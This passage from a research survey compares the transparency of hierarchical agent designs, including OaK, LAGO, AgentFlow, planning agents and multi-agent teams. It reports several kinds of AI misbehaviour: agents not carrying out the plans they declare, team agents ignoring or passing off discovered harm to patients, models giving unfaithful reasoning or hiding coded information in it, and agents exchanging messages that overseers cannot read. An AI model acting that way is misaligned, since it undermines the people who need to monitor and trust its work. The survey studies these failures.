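Yann LeCun, another critic of relying on language models, proposed a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He divides the agent by function. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts what the sequence would lead to, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The actor then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores the states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

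The cost module has a fixed part, where designers build in basic costs that work like pain or hunger, and a learned part, a critic that predicts future costs. People could use this module to read and set what the agent is trying to avoid, and to add safety constraints. In OaK, by contrast, the designer supplies one reward signal and the agent creates all its other goals.

Researchers have built parts of LeCun's design. The planner H-JEPA takes its name from his proposal for a hierarchical world model. In both H-JEPA and HWM, the cost is essentially the distance between a predicted state and a goal that someone has supplied. This is much simpler than LeCun's cost module. Neither planner has a configurator to decide what the agent should do next, and LeCun left open how a configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals. The Tech reports that he has raised over a billion dollars for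 a laboratory that pursues alternatives to language models.

OaK specifies where subgoals come from, since every highly ranked feature produces one. But it needs a source of good features, which Sutton lists among the unsolved problems. Both designs are therefore least complete in how the agent decides what is worth achieving.

### What people could inspect

Sutton and his colleagues argue for OaK on the grounds of learning and planning, not transparency. Nobody has tested how well people understand an OaK agent, so we can only infer from the design whether it would be transparent.

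Each option belongs to one subtask, each subtask belongs to one feature, and each option has its own model, so an engineer could check options individually. If the planner favoured the doorway option, the engineer could look up the reward and result its model predicts, then run the option many times to test the prediction. This would work even if the feature had no name. Removing the option and planning again would show how much the agent's values depended on it.

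The two predictions are ambiguous, however. An entry of 0.886 for the doorway could mean certain arrival after 12 steps or an 89.5% chance of arrival after one step, because the model multiplies probability and delay together. Ringstrom and Schrater's forecasts give them separately. The model also averages over outcomes. Suppose an option ends half the time with a key in hand and the door shut, and half the time with no key and the door open. Ignoring the discount, the model predicts 0.5 for "has key" and 0.5 for "door open". It would predict the same if the option ended half the time with the key in hand and the door open, and half the time with no key and the door shut. Sutton and colleagues show that averages are enough for planning when values are a weighted sum of features, but a person may need to know which outcomes occur together.

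Even a well-named feature can mislead an observer about what an option does. In the two-room maze, an agent that starts the doorway option close to the goal goes to the goal instead, because the reward there outweighs the bonus. An observer who called the option "go to the doorway" would predict the wrong direction in those cells. The bonus weight also changes the route, so an accurate description has to include the feature, the bonus and the main reward.

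The agent also does not have to carry out the options it plans with. In the experiments, planning only improved the estimated values, as in Dyna, so the agent could choose single moves using values calculated partly from the doorway option without ever running that option. To explain a move, an engineer would need a record of which option produced the highest result in each update.

Features that the agent invents are a bigger problem. The doorway is easy to understand because people put it there. An OaK agent would build features from other features, and ordinary language may have no words for the results. Javed gives a human example in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that elite athletes divide their movements into parts that need peculiar terms, and that an athlete who trains alone may have no names for those parts. An engineer could watch an unnamed option and describe it, as Lintunen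 and Machado did with Wayfarer's options, but doing this for hundreds of options would take a long time. The descriptions could also go out of date because every component keeps learning.

Designers could make such an agent easier to understand by supplying some named features, as Kulkarni and colleagues did with the doors, ladders and key in h-DQN. Sutton, however, wants the agent to contain nothing specific to any world, because he believes built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds an agent back. A less strict version could include a few named features for the outcomes people most need to monitor, such as damage to a robot, and let the agent invent the rest. Each option's model could then predict those outcomes in terms people understand, even if nobody could say what the option was for.

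## Language-model agents built from planners and sub-agents

An OaK agent might build hundreds of options that nobody can name. Agents made from language models start with an advantage in transparency, because their modules exchange instructions and results in ordinary English. Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files. In the simplest design, known as ReAct, one model reasons about the task, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. On a long task the transcript fills up with old results, and early mistakes carry over into later steps. Many developers therefore divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and transcript.

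### Sub-agents as options

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LAGO*, treat these sub-agents as options, because each one runs for many steps and then returns control. Their "agent-option" has four parts:

- **Specification:** a text that sets out the sub-agent's role, goal, permitted tools, form of input and output, and limits
- **Policy:** a language model that calls tools in a loop
- **Stopping rule:** the run ends when the sub-agent finishes, fails or reaches its limit
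- **Verifier:** a check on whether the result is valid

The verifier does roughly what the critic did in h-DQN, which tested whether the worker had reached the key.

In LAGO, a meta-agent acts as the manager. Suppose software fails a test because it misreads time zones. The meta-agent divides the repair into sub-tasks and searches a library for sub-agents whose specifications match. If it finds none, it writes a specification, perhaps for a "datetime-parser", and runs the new sub-agent. A new sub-agent enters the library only if its result passes the verifier and its specification differs enough from those already there. From time to time, LAGO merges near-duplicates and removes sub-agents that are rarely used or fail later checks.

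In the main system, Wu and colleagues use the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with fixed weights for the meta-agent and every sub-agent, and only the library changes. An engineer can therefore rewrite one specification without altering any other skill, which is hard to guarantee when skills share a network that is still learning. But LAGO has no counterpart to OaK's option models. A specification describes what a sub-agent should do, and nothing in the library predicts how often the sub-agent will succeed or what state it will leave behind.

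### What the library contributed

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. An agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's tests. LAGO solved 58.6% of them in one attempt each. On a fixed subset of 150 tasks, Wu and colleagues ran two other agent programs with the same model:

| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, a single ReAct loop | 49.3% |
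| Terminus 2, a stronger single agent | 57.3% |
| LAGO | 60.3% |

Wu and colleagues put the uncertainty at about eight percentage points, so LAGO's lead over Terminus 2 could easily be chance. They did not give the three programs equal budgets for computation or context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In other tests with the same model, the other two programs scored around 60% with a context of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). LAGO's advantage over the simple loop may therefore come partly from working better with a smaller context. The paper does not report token use or monetary cost, an important omission because LAGO runs several agents while the other programs each run one.

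An ablation on 50 tasks removed parts of the system:

| Version | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 30 |
| Content of reused sub-agents shuffled | 28 |
| No division into sub-tasks | 26 |
| No library | 24 |

With so few tasks, each score is uncertain by about 14 percentage points, so none of these differences is reliable. The shuffled version matters most for transparency because it changes what the modules contain. If a "datetime-parser" works almost as well with the wrong content, we can learn little from its name about why the system succeeded. A larger experiment could show whether this is the case.

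In one run over the 150 tasks, LAGO reused sub-agents from its library 276 times and created 51 new ones, while the library shrank from 123 entries to 86. This frequent reuse doesn't show that the skills are distinct. Liu and Jing's agents also used all eight of their options, even though those options turned out to be flawed copies of one policy.

The quality of the meta-agent seems to have a clearer effect. On 50 harder software tasks, a single agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 34%, and LAGO with that model in both roles solved 50%. Replacing only the meta-agent with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, lowered the score to 34%. Wu and colleagues then trained the smaller model to imitate successful divisions of tasks, which raised the score to 40%, with five tasks gained and two lost. The lost tasks had been divided into sub-tasks so narrow that the sub-agents missed unusual cases. This was the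 only training in the study, and it used no reinforcement learning. It did not improve results on web-search questions. When the small model also served as the sub-agents, LAGO solved at most 6% of the software tasks, so good instructions could not make up for weak sub-agents.

### Training a planner with the final reward

AgentFlow does use reinforcement learning, but on only one module. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built it from four copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which work in a loop:

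1. The planner reads the question and a shared memory, writes a sub-goal and picks a tool.
2. The executor runs the tool.
3. The verifier judges whether the memory now holds enough to answer the question. If it doesn't, the program records the turn in the memory and the loop starts again.
4. Once the verifier is satisfied or the turns run out, the generator writes the answer.

The planner may act five times before anyone knows whether the answer is right, which makes credit assignment difficult. Li and colleagues give every turn the same reward: 1 if a separate language model judges the final answer correct, and 0 if not. The system attempts each question eight times, and the training method, Flow-GRPO, compares each attempt with the others:

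A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every planner turn in a successful attempt gets an A of 1.73, and every turn in a failed one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of turns from successful attempts more probable and the text of turns from failed attempts less probable. Two limits keep the planner from changing too much at once or drifting too far from the original model.

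A pointless search in a successful attempt receives as much credit as the search that found the answer. The planner is also penalized if the executor carries out a good instruction badly. These errors should partly cancel out over many questions, since pointless searches also occur in failed attempts. The feedback is not independent by Chang and colleagues' test, because all the turns share one score. Li and colleagues accept this to avoid hand-made scores for intermediate steps, which they consider unreliable.

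The results are average accuracies in per cent. All the comparison models are now long superseded.

| Benchmarks | Best other 7B system | GPT-4o | AgentFlow, untrained | AgentFlow, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four on search | 42.4 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 19.1 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
| Three on mathematics | 37.0 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| Two on science | 59.4 | 45.5 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

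Without training, the four modules beat the other small systems only on search. An experiment on six of the benchmarks changed only the planner. Using GPT-4o as the planner raised average accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and training the small planner with reinforcement learning raised it by 17.2. Training the small planner to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered accuracy by 19.0 points. Copying good plans evidently did not teach the planner how to handle unexpected tool results.

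Because the planner names its tools, the effect of training is partly visible. On medical questions, the share of tool calls that went to Google fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while Wikipedia's rose from zero to 59.8%. Li and colleagues argue that the shared memory ensures "transparency and controllability" because it explicitly records every turn. The memory does show which sub-goals the planner wrote and what the tools returned, but not why the planner chose one sub-goal over another. The reward depends only on the answer, so training doesn't encourage the planner to describe its aims accurately. Keeping the other three modules fixed probably helps keep the planner's instructions understandable, because an ordinary language model has to be able to follow them. If all four modules trained together, the words they share could change meaning, as "north" might have done in Karkus and colleagues'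 robot.

### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

People can read a written plan before the agent acts, but it helps explain the agent's behavior only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans. Each agent chose a type of plan and wrote out the steps, and the researchers gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct loop running the same model. A program then removed steps that involved no action and matched the rest to what the agent did. A run counted as faithful if every remaining step happened in the declared order, even if the agent took other actions in between. For example, an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine could look at a second countertop first and still pass.

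| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated housework (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. In the housework tasks, they kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but to between 5% and 21% of those with six or seven. Part of this decline occurs because missing one step fails the whole plan, and longer plans have more steps to miss.

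The exact percentages are uncertain, because two people who judged 100 of the housework runs agreed on only 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.35, and the program agreed with each of them about equally well. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, for example when the plan sends the agent to the fridge for a tomato but there is one on the counter. An observer who relied on the plan would still have predicted the wrong actions.

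The plans also had little influence on success. With DeepSeek-V4, writing a plan first raised the success rate in the housework tasks from 44.0% to 48.0% and lowered it in software repair from 38.4% to 36.0%. A language model's ratings of plan quality hardly correlated with success in the housework tasks, so a plan that reads well is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

Oota and colleagues then wrote programs that enforce each type of plan, for example by passing sub-goals to workers in the declared order. In the housework tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rose to 55.6% with a fixed list of steps, 84.0% with a hierarchy of sub-goals and 91.8% with a search that tried three or four plans and kept the best result. Following a fixed list therefore brought only a modest gain, while larger gains came from dividing the task or from trying several plans, which also takes more computation. Enforcing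 a plan helps an observer because the plan then determines which step the agent attempts next. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the plan, and only 30% to 41% of the hierarchical housework plans ran to completion within the step limit.

People can also write the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of programming agents under eight variations of a supplied plan. A standard plan helped the agents solve more tasks, and periodic reminders reduced plan violations. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

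### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still contribute to a bad result if the problem lies between its task and another agent's. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work, and the coders could not message each other. All the agents in a team ran the same model, one of five Anthropic models.

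One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

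Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Opus 4.1, the gap was about five points. But in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how its teams would behave on another task.

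To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another language model read every transcript and support each finding with a quotation. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some left it to a colleague, argued that it didn't matter or carried on without comment. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted repair, the difference was four points. In the news task, these behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the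 analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

Changes to the team's structure are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. The table gives the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
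| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, having a safety lead restored testing and repair. The document hardly affected either, and seems to have worked instead by making the coders more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical ratings of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

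This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to understand a system by inspecting its modules. Each coder's instructions and code could look reasonable even when the whole program was unsafe, because no module was assigned to check the safety of the whole. Still, the readable transcripts made the diagnosis possible, and the diagnosis led to a repair that worked, at least on the sepsis task.

### What text between modules leaves out

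Director's goal is a list of 1,024 numbers that an observer needs a decoder to turn into a picture, whereas a message such as "correct the time-zone offset in the date parser" can be read directly. A message can also express things that a picture can't, such as a condition, a prohibition or a reason.

A meta-agent's instruction to a sub-agent deserves more trust than the reason it gives for that instruction. The sub-agent receives the instruction but not the meta-agent's internal activity, so the instruction is part of what causes the sub-agent's behaviour, as Director's goal is for the worker. An engineer can test this by editing the instruction and checking whether the behaviour changes. The reason is a claim about what happened inside the meta-agent, which could have written the same words even if something else had determined its choice.

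Language models do give reasons of this kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments that test a model's explanations by changing its input and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. It also cites earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", giving an argument each time. In other cases, the written reasoning contained nothing false but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted the action.

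A message can mislead even when it looks responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were instructed to work faithfully from sources whose content they tended to resist. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. That argument would look sensible to a reader who had not seen the original instruction. The next module in a chain often has not seen it, and neither has a person who reads only the messages. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning that it had done so.

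*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its real process. The model may make up a justification afterwards, use the text as a working aid that reveals little of the computation, or hide coded information in it. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for these failures.

The receiver may also misuse an accurate message. Conventional distributed software has fixed formats that help to detect transmission errors. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that language-model agents often exchange free text instead, which each agent interprets in its own way. In the controlled tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), models sometimes had trouble using messages that contained all the necessary information. An engineer would have to compare the message with what the receiver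 did, as Oota and colleagues did with plans, because reading the message alone would not reveal this fault.

Text is also slow, which gives developers a reason to replace it. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), agents passed their internal activity to each other directly, without extra training, and only the last agent wrote text. Compared with agents that exchanged text, the system was about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens, with accuracy up to 14.6% higher. Under the assumptions of the paper's theory, a 14-billion-parameter model would need several hundred tokens to write out what a single internal step can hold, so even an honest message is a drastic summary. But an engineer who wanted to know what one of these agents had told another would need a decoder, as with Director's goals.
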